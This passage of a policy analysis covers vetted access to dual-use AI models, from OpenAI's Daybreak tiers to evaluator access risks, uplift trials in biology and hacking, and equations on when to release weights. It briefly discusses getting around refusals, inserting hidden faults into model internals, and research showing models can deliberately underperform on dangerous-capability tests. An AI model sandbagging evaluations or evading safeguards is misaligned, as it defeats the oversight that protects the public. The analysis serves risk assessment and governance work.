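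| Level | Who can get it | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary users | General models with the usual safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals of defensive work on some models, such as GPT-6 Sol |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Fewer refusals on newer models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, and access to specialised hacking models |

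The level a user needs depends on the model as well as the task. Blue members get GPT-6.2 Astra only with its standard safeguards, and even Red members need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI is working on giving Blue members reduced refusals on the earlier Astra model, which would make this a staged release to a wider group.

Individuals applying for OpenAI's trusted cyber access must be at least 18, have a paid plan, prove their identity and protect their account with a physical security key. The identity check includes a government ID and signals such as the health of the person's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Organisations may have to describe their security capabilities and the work they plan to do. OpenAI also considers whether an applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, and buying a contract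 does not guarantee approval.

These checks are better at establishing who someone is than what they intend. A criminal with a real passport and a plausible job might pass. But OpenAI would know the person's name, which may deter some people from applying and makes others easier to trace.

In May 2026, OpenAI demonstrated what each level unlocked. Standard GPT-5.5 refused to write the React exploit. The version for approved defenders wrote it but refused to use it on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, prepared an attack on the named site and tested it on a local copy. The request contained no proof that the user had permission to attack the site, so the main safeguard was OpenAI's earlier vetting of the user.

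OpenAI trained that version mainly to refuse less often and did not intend it to be much better at hacking than GPT-5.5. The public model therefore had roughly the same abilities but refused more often. Anyone who got around those refusals would have gained much of what vetted users had without applying, so vetting can only be as effective as the public model's safeguards.

Members can lose access if they remove their security key or switch to an ineligible plan. OpenAI's participant terms for organisations allow it to suspend a customer at its sole discretion, without a refund. Customers may not share their credentials with outsiders and must report suspected misuse immediately.

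Biologists would need different checks. Anthropic's planned programme for them would presumably have to consider an applicant's training and laboratory, and Zhang's radicalised researcher has both. A university post is some evidence of a legitimate purpose, but it also gives a would-be attacker two of the six attributes that make misuse easier. A biology programme would therefore depend more on references, monitoring and the lab's own supervision than on proof of expertise.

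### Access for outside evaluators

Evaluators often need deeper access than defenders do, which creates different risks. Hurel and colleagues work with the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They held three workshops in late 2025 and drew on 39 experts to make a matrix of access types and security risks for closed models. Google supported the project. Part of the matrix looks like this:

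| Access | Model theft | Bypassing safeguards | Stolen credentials | Access that outlasts its purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries and reading outputs | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | Medium | Not rated |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | Medium | High |
| Using the servers that run the model | Medium | Low | High | High |

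A "high" rating means that an attack would be much harder without that type of access, not that the attack is likely. The ratings come from expert judgement, and many of the report's real examples did not involve evaluators, so neither shows how often evaluators leak models or lose control of their accounts.

The matrix assigns some risk even to basic queries, because someone can use a model's answers to train a copy. Changing a model's internals has the highest overall risk rating, since an attacker could remove safeguards or insert a hidden fault that affects later users. The matrix has no rating for the risk that someone who can still read a model's weights after their contract ends could copy them, which looks like a mistake.

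Hurel and colleagues match each risk with controls. Developers can set credentials to expire automatically and let evaluators inspect weights only in an environment that blocks exports. Developers and evaluators can both screen staff and review logs. These measures let a developer grant deep access for a limited time. This is often better than refusing it, because an evaluator with too little access may miss a dangerous ability. But small evaluation groups may struggle to pay for the security that developers require.

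### How well vetting works

A vetting scheme can mistakenly approve people who will misuse the model or refuse people who won't. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says its checks are not expected to prevent all misuse. The help pages do not give a rate for either kind of mistake.

Because few applicants are likely to be attackers, even a fairly accurate screening scheme could refuse many more defenders than attackers. Suppose 100,000 people apply, 100 of them are attackers, and the scheme stops 90% of the attackers but also refuses 5% of everyone else. It would stop 90 attackers, let in 10, and refuse 4,995 legitimate users, or about 55 for each attacker stopped. Refusing that many legitimate users might be worthwhile if each attacker could cause enormous damage, but less so if attackers could get similar help from an open-weight model.

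There is some public evidence of wrongful refusals. In August 2026, users of OpenAI's forum reported in *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* that they had suddenly lost Daybreak Blue. OpenAI later acknowledged that this was its error and told affected users to reapply. Some reported then failing the identity check, and at least one said they could not try again after three failures. Support staff could not restore the users' earlier approval or explain the result.

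Another user described a similar problem caused by the security rules in *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*. They had been approved since April, but their work account was not eligible for the required security settings. Support suggested a personal account, which then failed verification. These forum posts show that a user can lose access without having done anything suspicious, but not how common such problems are, since people who keep their access have little reason to post.

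Daybreak is not available in every region, and individuals cannot apply for Red, however skilled they are. An independent researcher who develops exploits so that companies can fix their software may therefore have to join an approved organisation. The participant terms also require customers to cover third-party claims, without limit, if someone uses their credentials in breach of the rules. A large bank can probably accept that risk more easily than a three-person security firm.

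Shared credentials are harder to assess. A physical security key makes it hard to steal an account through phishing, but it does not stop an approved user from running requests for someone else. OpenAI's terms forbid this. The company may notice unusual activity, but an approved tester who works for many clients might look much like someone selling access.

Low misuse among approved users would not prove that vetting works, because people willing to show their passport and buy a security key were probably less likely to misuse the model in the first place. Comparing them with ordinary users would not separate this difference from the effect of the checks. A better test would measure how many trained testers get approved when they apply under false but realistic identities, and would include an independent review of a random sample of refusals.

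### Who decides which users are trusted

Decisions about who gets access to a model affect more than the applicant. When Anthropic chose the first organisations for Project Glasswing, it also determined who could look for flaws before similar tools spread. A security company with early access may win customers from one without it, and a country whose defenders are left out may be less prepared for an attack.

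Four Comcast employees argue for published eligibility rules in a paper for Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute. They say that no single developer knows which software matters most across power grids, banks and telephone networks, so private selection will leave gaps. Excluded organisations also cannot tell whether a developer considered them too risky, found them irrelevant or didn't know about them.

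The proposed framework would specify who is eligible, what participants must do, in what order they get access, who coordinates the process, and who sets the rules and penalties. It is modeled on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which researchers report a software flaw privately so the company can fix it before they publish. The disclosure procedure is public even though the flaws are initially secret.

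The comparison is useful but imperfect, because a researcher who reports a flaw gives a company information it can use to fix the flaw, while a developer that approves a user gives them an ability they could use to harm someone else. Published criteria might also help an attacker prepare a convincing application. A developer can reduce this risk by publishing who qualifies and how to appeal, but keeping its fraud detection methods secret.

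Published rules can also be unfair. The Comcast paper proposes favouring organisations whose disruption would harm national security, the economy or public safety. That is a sensible way to protect many people quickly, but it suits a large telecommunications company better than an independent researcher. Most of the coordinating bodies it suggests are American, so foreign defenders might still have little influence.

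Government control would not necessarily solve this either. Elected governments are more accountable to the public than AI companies, but they have reasons to put their own citizens first. The US export controls of June 2026 barred foreign nationals, both attackers and defenders, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Developers could address part of the fairness objection while keeping the final decision. They could let refused applicants appeal to someone outside the company, and publish approval rates by country and size of organisation to show whether they refuse small and foreign defenders more often. Attackers would learn little from either step about how to pass the checks.

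## Experiments on whether a capability adds to risk

Checking users is worthwhile only if the model would let some of them do harm they could not otherwise do. Developers rarely measure this directly. They usually have scores from capability tests, and sometimes results from an experiment in which people attempt a task with and without the model.

### From a test score to harm

A developer who restricts a model because of a high score is assuming several things. The model must be able to do in practice what it did in the test, people with the model must do better than people without it, and their success must cause harm that would not have happened anyway. The extra harm from a release is roughly:

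N × (p₁ − p₀) × H

N is the number of people who try to misuse the model, p₁ is each person's chance of success with it, p₀ is that person's chance with the best substitute (whatever they would use instead), and H is the harm from each success. A test score is evidence only about p₁.

A model that scores well on its own may not help the people who use it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) reports a trial in which AI models working alone identified the right conditions in 94.9% of test cases. Members of the public who used the same models identified relevant conditions in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was no better than the control group. Neither standard tests of medical knowledge nor tests with simulated patients predicted this failure.

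The step from a user's success to actual harm is harder to study because nobody can ethically run the experiment, so the best available evidence is opinion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful at laboratory work. They expected harm to rise by less than skill, presumably because an attacker also needs a motive, materials and a way to avoid being caught. Their estimate is of a correlation, since a fivefold result would also be a sign that AI had improved in other ways.

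An attribute can be correlated with risk without causing it. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a comparison by Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions, of 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not. Teams with AI completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks, and among elite teams, up to 4.1 times as many. But the teams seem to have chosen whether to use AI. A team that could set up a working agent for a three-day competition was probably better prepared in other ways, so part of the difference may come from the teams rather than the AI.

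A model's attributes tend to change together, so a rise in misuse after a launch could have several explanations. To find the cause, researchers have to change one attribute while keeping the others the same, or decide at random who gets the model.

### Six steps for judging marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out what a study would have to cover to show that open-weight models add to a particular kind of misuse. Their framework has six steps:

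1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the existing risk, meaning how much of this misuse happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. Give evidence of the marginal risk, by comparing open models with closed models, web search or older software.
5. Assess how easily people could defend against the new risk.
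6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues picked one earlier study for each of seven kinds of misuse and checked it against these steps. Six studies fell short. The exception, a study of computer-generated child sexual abuse material, had measured how common such images were on the forums where people share them.

The studies were weakest on the fourth step, evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues found no adequate evidence of it in the studies of phishing, hacking, disinformation and biological weapons. The phishing study did not examine whether emails written by a model would get past email filters. The biological study did not compare the model's help with what people could find online. The hacking study, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, gave no evidence that open models had contributed to attacks. None of the six studies could show on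 its own that publishing weights had increased risk, though these gaps do not make the studies wrong.

Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two cases. They judged the marginal risk of using open models to find software flaws to be low, because attackers already had automated tools for this and defenders could use the models as well. They judged the marginal risk of fake sexual images of real people to be considerable, because anyone can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person and run it on a phone or laptop, and such images had already harmed people. The weights cannot be recalled in either case, so the difference lay in how much easier the model made the misuse and whether anyone could defend against it.

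The conclusion about software flaws assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. By 2026 the second assumption looked doubtful, as RAND's later experiments suggest.

The framework deals only with risk, not with how to weigh it against the benefits of release or the drawbacks of not releasing. It also cannot cover kinds of misuse that nobody has thought of.

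### When each release raises the baseline

When developers compare each new model with existing ones, small increases in risk can add up to a large increase that nobody decided to accept. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success without AI, and ten developers publish weights one after another, each model adding one percentage point to that chance. Each developer can truthfully report a marginal risk of one percentage point, but after the tenth release the attacker's chance of success is 11%.

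Defenders of the marginal test can reply that it correctly measures what one developer's decision changes. If nine models are already on people's hard drives, withholding the tenth lowers the attacker's chance of success only from 11% to 10%. That seems right, and it means the developer of the tenth model would give up all its benefits for a small gain in safety. But a government, or an industry setting common rules, is choosing whether all ten releases should happen, so the relevant figure is their combined increase of ten percentage points.

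A developer can serve both purposes by reporting two comparisons, one with the best substitute available now and one with a fixed starting point, such as a person with only a search engine. Someone also has to set a limit in advance on the total measured by the second comparison, or increases in it will have no consequence. The fixed comparison is getting harder to make because people now encounter AI in search results and at work, so a control group without it is increasingly artificial. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who run trials of AI assistance, and the experts described shifting baselines among their difficulties.

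Another reply is that defences improve too, which is why the framework includes its fifth step. If software companies use each new model to fix flaws before attackers find them, the attacker's chance may stay at 1%. This helps only where defenders can act in time. A company can issue a software update in days, but a new vaccine takes much longer.

The replies don't settle which models belong in the baseline. A hosted model with filters is a poor substitute for published weights, and counting it would let a developer justify a permanent release by citing a model that can still be withdrawn. It would be safer to count only models whose weights are already public and the help people can reliably get from hosted models despite their safeguards.

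### Automated capability tests

Automated tests are the cheapest evidence on p₁, and developers can run them on every new model. For years a low score was reassuring, because a model that knew less about viruses than an expert was unlikely to help one, but that reassurance has mostly gone. METR (2026) notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Drawing on two years of testing, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months.

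Developers have responded with tests that look more like research. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three from OpenAI's November release. In the first, the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, which the model cannot have memorised, though 21 is a small number from which to judge scientific ability. The second grades new methods for computational biology on accuracy and novelty. In the third, the model carries out simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms.

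A simulation leaves out much of what goes wrong in a laboratory. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of planning for work with DNA, cannot capture all the variation in materials and handling. It also gives the model one fixed request, whereas a scientist working with the model would answer its questions and tell it when a step failed. Since the simulator reports only the first error that blocks the work, an otherwise sound plan may get a low score.

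A simulated test can underestimate a model's ability as well as overestimate it. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot to assemble pieces of DNA. The robot succeeded in all three real experiments, a better rate than in the simulated version of the test. This is probably because the researchers in the real experiments kept running the model's instructions and showing it the error messages until the errors stopped, whereas in the simulation the model did not always check its own work. Three experiments are too few to estimate a success rate.

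Hacking tests are closer to the real activity than tests that ask a model questions about viruses, because a model that breaks into a practice network has carried out much of an actual attack. However, practice networks usually lack a security team trying to stop the attack.

### Biology trials with novices

An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people succeed at a task. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without the model, so that skill and motivation should be about equal in both groups, and then compare the groups' success rates. The difference is an estimate of p₁ − p₀ for people like the volunteers.

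The uplift has been large on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems. Ten people from fields like English and philosophy took the written tests over two months, and 47 people with scientific backgrounds and some programming experience did the longer coding tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, though the models alone often did better than novices using them.

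A ratio like this can mislead without the rates behind it. *Novice Uplift?*, a critique on a personal blog, points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so novices with AI still got most answers wrong. An accuracy of 17% would be close to useless to an attacker who needs a dozen correct steps in a row, but it could matter a good deal to one who can check each answer and try again.

The largest trial in a physical laboratory found much less. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to work through five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but with a harmless product. Participants got safety training but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to ask for. Of these, 76 could use the internet with AI blocked,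 and the other 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety classifiers. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, although the second came close. People with AI finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

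The trial was too small to establish that AI gave novices no real help in the laboratory, though many people took its result as a sign of that. So few people finished that the main result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6, which would move it from 6.6% to somewhere between about 1.6% and 17%. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the rate to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it.

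After the trial, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site, which ran the trial, calls this a positive trend in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* The upper end of the range is probably the most useful for a release decision, because it suggests that mid-2025 models did not make novices five or ten times as successful at this kind of task.

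### Why the laboratory result was so small

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and cannot easily get from text. If that were the only reason, even a perfect chatbot would add little risk, and developers could worry less about novices.

A reanalysis of the trial, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), casts doubt on whether hands-on work was the main obstacle. It draws on participants' notebooks and chats with the models for a task that involved assembling DNA. In the original data, 56 people in the AI group appeared to have chosen the right materials, and only 12 of them (21%) then succeeded. But many of the 56 had requested a mixture of right and wrong materials. Only 29 people used the right materials with the right method in their last attempt, which raises the success rate to 41% (12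 of 29).

So a good part of the failure happened in planning, where the models had often given wrong advice. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. The 41% may overstate the participants' hands-on skills, since those who identified the right materials were perhaps the most able. Still, bad advice is a barrier that disappears when the model improves, so a developer should not rely on it when publishing weights.

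In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) of SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, go further. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak defence. This is informed opinion, based on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. The trial gives it some support, because more than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard without a teacher.

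The trial also left out some real obstacles. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or join the tasks into one project. These obstacles would make misuse harder in reality than in the trial, but better models and more practised users would make it easier, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

### A hacking trial and its rapid sequel

RAND ran a similar trial for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026, this time on hacking. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues gave 157 people, from novices to technically trained users, three simulated attacks to complete (*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, 2026). Half had AI chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

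On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. Most of these differences were not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI. The estimated gains were larger for novices, whereas Hack The Box found that elite teams gained most. Random assignment makes RAND's comparison fairer, but its participants also had different tools. They had chatbots, while the competition teams had agents that act on their own.

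AI helped novices mostly at the start of an attack. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them some basic skills and the motivation to carry on. If they are right, a release could raise N as well as p₁, because people who would have given up might keep trying. A trial that pays volunteers to attempt a task cannot measure how many people would attempt it unprompted.

Refusals also affected the result. Half of the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. RAND therefore measured the combined effect of the models' abilities and their safeguards. That is the right measure for a hosted model with the same safeguards, but it probably understates the effect of an open-weight model, because users can remove the refusals.

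RAND published the trial in May 2026, and a June study by its own researchers superseded it. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that can run commands itself, using Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process got stuck. In the earlier trial, people had eight hours and a chatbot, and nearly all of them failed the harder challenges.

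A developer who had published a model's weights based on the first trial would have seen the evidence change about a month later. The second result is limited because the target systems had no defenders and the study did not test ordinary novices. But installing a program and describing a goal takes little skill, so the gap between what the model can do and what a novice can do with it is now small.

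### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

These trials used hosted models. Someone who downloads a model's weights can also train it further, so a test of the version the developer plans to publish may understate the risk. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to measure how dangerous others could make them. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

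OpenAI trained versions of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks in biology and hacking. This imitated an attacker with a lot of money and AI skill. It then compared these versions with two kinds of existing model:

- OpenAI's own o3, a closed model, did better than the altered gpt-oss. OpenAI had already judged that o3 was below its "High" capability threshold in both fields, so it concluded that gpt-oss was below it too.
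- Against other open-weight models, the altered gpt-oss might have slightly increased what was available in biology, but it did not substantially advance the state of the art.

Zhang reports results from a biology test of laboratory troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, on which gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's leading closed model. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, both open-weight, did about as well. The best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate of expert performance.

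The study set a good example for other developers by testing what would happen after release instead of assuming that the safeguards would hold. It also compared the model with the threshold, which limits the total risk, and with other open models, to show how much risk this release would add. The baseline problem calls for both comparisons.

However, the baseline of other open models changes quickly. R1-0528 and Kimi K2 had both come out within about the previous ten weeks. If OpenAI had compared gpt-oss with the best open models of early 2025, the added capability might have looked larger. The next developer could now count gpt-oss among the substitutes. The results are test scores, and no people attempted a real task. OpenAI was also judging its own product, and its findings contributed to the decision to publish it.

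### Filtering the training data

A developer can also try to change the attribute that makes weights risky to publish. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to do this in *Deep Ignorance* by removing documents about potentially dangerous biology from the training data, so that the model would never learn the material.

Researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. The models trained on filtered data knew much less about topics related to biological threats, with no measurable loss in unrelated abilities. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this as models with earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training.

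This is some of the clearest evidence that a design attribute affects risk and is not merely correlated with it. The models were the same size but had different training data, so neither size nor the developer's wealth can explain the result.

A major limitation, however, is that filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt or let the model search for it. Filtering therefore helps most where the information is hard to find. It would help less against hacking, because attackers need much the same programming knowledge that makes a coding model useful. It is also unclear how well the method would work on models hundreds of times larger, which might infer some of what the filter removed.

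Filtering also lowers the marginal risk of one release, but not necessarily the total risk. If an unfiltered model of similar ability is free to download, attackers will use that one. Filtering would then hinder legitimate researchers more than attackers, since a vaccine laboratory might need the same knowledge.

Some developers of specialised biological models instead rely on secrecy, publishing only part of how a model works. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces a test of that approach, in which coding agents try to re-create published tools from limited information. As agents get better at this, substitutes for a model will appear sooner, whatever its developer withheld.

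### Why a test can show danger more easily than safety

One success is enough to prove that a model can do something dangerous, while failures are much weaker evidence that it can't. If a model fails n times in a row under the same conditions, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n (with 95% confidence). After 100 failures, that limit is 3%. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 failures, and the model might still succeed with a better prompt or tool. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning whom Zhang quotes, told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can reveal danger but cannot establish safety.

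A model may also recognise that it is being tested and do worse than it could. *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij et al., 2024) showed that models can follow an instruction to fail tests of dangerous knowledge while doing normally on other tests. It did not show that models do this without being told to, but it means a low score could reflect either a lack of capability or deliberate failure. Training a model to do its best on dangerous tasks, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, makes deliberate failure less likely.

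People can also underperform. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine, though doing so might have helped them find out why an experiment had failed. A trial before release also does not measure gains that come later. METR expects that users could take a long time to learn what a model can do, and that outside developers may need months to build tools that make it more useful.

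Trials are also slow. Active Site's trial took four people more than a year to set up and run, and four new leading models came out while it was under way. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers run on each model. If a trial finds more uplift than expected, the developer can tighten its safeguards. METR points out that this works only if the developer can at least partly reverse the release. A developer that publishes weights needs the evidence before release, with a margin for tools that do not exist yet.

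Cost is a smaller obstacle than it seems. The trial cost $1.9 million. By METR's figures, one leading set of biology questions cost $2.9 million and another cost $0.4 million. METR thinks such work is held back by a shortage of people who can organise it.

### Separating the model from the way people use it

To decide who should get which kind of access, a developer needs to know what each kind adds. Few studies can answer that, because they change something else at the same time or do not involve users at all:

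| Study | What the researchers changed | What they could not separate |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Access to AI | The effects of individual models, since people could switch and new ones arrived partway through |
| Aguirre and colleagues | Access to AI | The models' abilities and their refusals |
| Sperisen and colleagues | The model and the way of using it | A better model and a better tool |
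| Wallace and colleagues | Further training of one model | High test scores and real help to an attacker |
| O'Brien and colleagues | The training data | Less knowledge and less real help to an attacker |

The two RAND studies differed in both the models and how they were run. The first tested chatbots from 2025 and found near-total failure, while the second tested an agent running 2026 models and found complete success. If the agent made most of the difference, a developer could offer the public a chat version and keep the agent for vetted users. That restriction would achieve little if the model made most of the difference, and anyone with API access could build a similar agent anyway. RAND could have separated the two effects by running the new models as chatbots and the old ones as agents.

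A fuller experiment would randomly assign novices and trained users to use one model through chat, an API or an agent, making six groups. The 16 trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed with experts had a median of 110 participants, which would put about 18 people in each group. If 10% succeeded with chat and 20% with an agent, there would be about two successes with chat and four with an agent, and researchers could not tell that difference from chance.

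Developers could provide larger samples through phased rollouts, which Paskov and colleagues list among the possible solutions. A developer with more eligible applicants than places could choose the first users by lottery, then compare their results with those of the people still waiting. This comparison would mostly measure useful work, because very few vetted applicants would attempt an attack. It could still show which access style helps beginners most, which could help the developer decide what to open to the public.

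## Mathematical models of who gains from release and who is delayed

Experiments compare a model with whatever people could use instead at the time. But better substitutes keep appearing, so a developer that withholds a model mainly delays people, and some wait longer than others. A state agency might steal a comparable model within a year, while a small hospital waits for someone to publish one it can afford. Withholding could then delay the hospital longer than the agency. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, expresses this argument in equations. Nobody has measured most of the quantities involved, but the equations show which ones a release decision depends on.

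### Four policies and three groups of people

Commey considers a developer that has finished a model useful for both attack and defence, such as one that finds software flaws. The developer chooses one of four policies:

| Policy | What the developer does | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | Hosts the model or limits who may use it | Can monitor use and withdraw the model | Many defenders go without |
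| Defenders first | Gives the model to selected defenders, then publishes the weights | Defenders may get a head start | Other defenders wait, and nobody can recall the weights later |
| Safeguarded open weights | Publishes the weights at once with default safeguards | Reaches all defenders and deters casual misuse | Skilled attackers can remove the safeguards |
| Minimally restricted open weights | Publishes the weights at once with few safeguards | Interferes least with legitimate work | Deters almost nobody |

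Each policy affects three groups differently:

- Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, look for a substitute if they cannot get the model. They might steal weights, distil a hosted model, buy access through a middleman or wait for a foreign release.
- Opportunistic adversaries misuse a model only when it is easy to get.
- Defenders are the many organisations and software maintainers who would use the model for protection.

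Defenders may be slower than sophisticated adversaries to find a substitute, since they often have less money and cannot steal one. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) adds that high prices, poor infrastructure or another state's export decision can cut a country's defenders off from the best models.

### How much capability a release adds

Suppose a group finds a substitute at a constant rate of λ a year. If λ is 0.95, its chance of finding one on any given day is about 0.95 ÷ 365, or 0.26%. The chance that it still has no substitute after t years is the chance that it fails every day until then, which is very close to e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718.

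A release adds something only if the group would otherwise still have nothing. If the full capability is worth q to the group, the expected capability that the release adds at time t is:

q × e^(−λt)

Commey's illustrative rates of finding a substitute (λ) are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. The average wait is 1 ÷ λ, or about 1.05 years for the adversaries and 1.43 years for the defenders. Opportunists have almost no way to find a substitute, so their rate is close to zero.

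| Group | Rate per year | Added after one year | Added after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 39% of q | 15% of q |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 50% of q | 25% of q |
| Opportunistic adversaries | About 0 | Nearly all of q | Nearly all of q |

On these figures, release helps defenders more than sophisticated adversaries, but it helps opportunists most of all. Whether it makes people safer depends on what each group does with the capability. Suppose that q is the same for everyone, and that sophisticated adversaries do as much harm with a unit of capability as defenders prevent with one. Defenders then gain only 11 percentage points more than sophisticated adversaries (50 − 39). If opportunists as a group did more than about 11% as much harm per unit as sophisticated adversaries, the release would do more harm than good, even before accounting for the fact that it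 can never be recalled.

The comparison also reverses if defenders find substitutes faster than adversaries do. In Commey's example, where the rates are 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release adds 82% of the capability for adversaries and 22% for defenders. That adversaries would get the capability anyway is therefore a good argument for release only if they would find substitutes faster than defenders would.

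In the extreme case where a hostile state already has an equivalent model, withholding release does not reduce that state's ability and may leave its targets worse defended. Withholding can still be right, but only if it prevents enough misuse by opportunists and enough permanent losses to outweigh what defenders and other users lose.

### The chance that defenders get a head start

Giving defenders a model first protects people only after the defenders have used it, for example to find flaws and get patches installed. Let μ be the rate at which selected defenders finish this work, and τ the time until the developer publishes the weights. Defenders get a real head start only if they finish before publication and before sophisticated adversaries find a substitute.

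The chance density for finishing at time t is μ × e^(−μt), and the chance that adversaries still have nothing at that point is e^(−λ_S × t), where λ_S is the adversaries' rate. Multiplying the two and adding up the results from time 0 to τ gives:

μ ÷ (μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

The fraction μ ÷ (μ + λ_S) is the chance that defenders would win a race with no time limit. The expression in brackets is the chance that somebody wins before publication.

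If defenders need six months on average (μ = 2), λ_S = 0.95 and the window is half a year, the chance of a head start is 68% × 77%, or about 52%. With Commey's baseline of μ = 2.5, it is about 60%.

Doubling the window to a year raises the defenders' chance from 52% to 64%, while doubling their speed raises it to 74%. So a developer might achieve more by paying for engineers to test and install patches than by postponing publication. A long window can also be nearly useless. If defenders need two years on average and adversaries need three months, a one-year window gives defenders an 11% chance, and no extension could raise it above 11.1%.

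The defenders' speed is hard to measure because they must be timed until the protection is in place. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, could tell when companies with early access to an Anthropic model fixed their flaws, but not when users installed the fixes. Commey also leaves out the possibility that a selected defender leaks the model.

### How fast adversaries must be before release is better

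Withholding a model's weights achieves less against adversaries who can quickly replace them. Commey calculates how quickly adversaries must find substitutes for publishing the weights to be the better policy, assuming that harm rises in proportion to capability.

The calculation discounts the future at a rate ρ of 0.35 a year, so harm two years from now counts about half as much as harm today. Withholding then prevents the following share of the harm that sophisticated adversaries would do if they had the model immediately:

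ρ ÷ (λ_S + ρ)

With λ_S = 0.95 the share is 0.35 ÷ 1.30, or 27%. Publishing is better if its other effects are worth more than this. Those effects are the benefits to users and defenders, minus opportunistic misuse and the cost of irreversibility. Let B be their total, measured as a fraction of the harm that sophisticated adversaries would do with immediate access. A little algebra turns Commey's threshold into:

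λ_S > ρ × (1 − B) ÷ B

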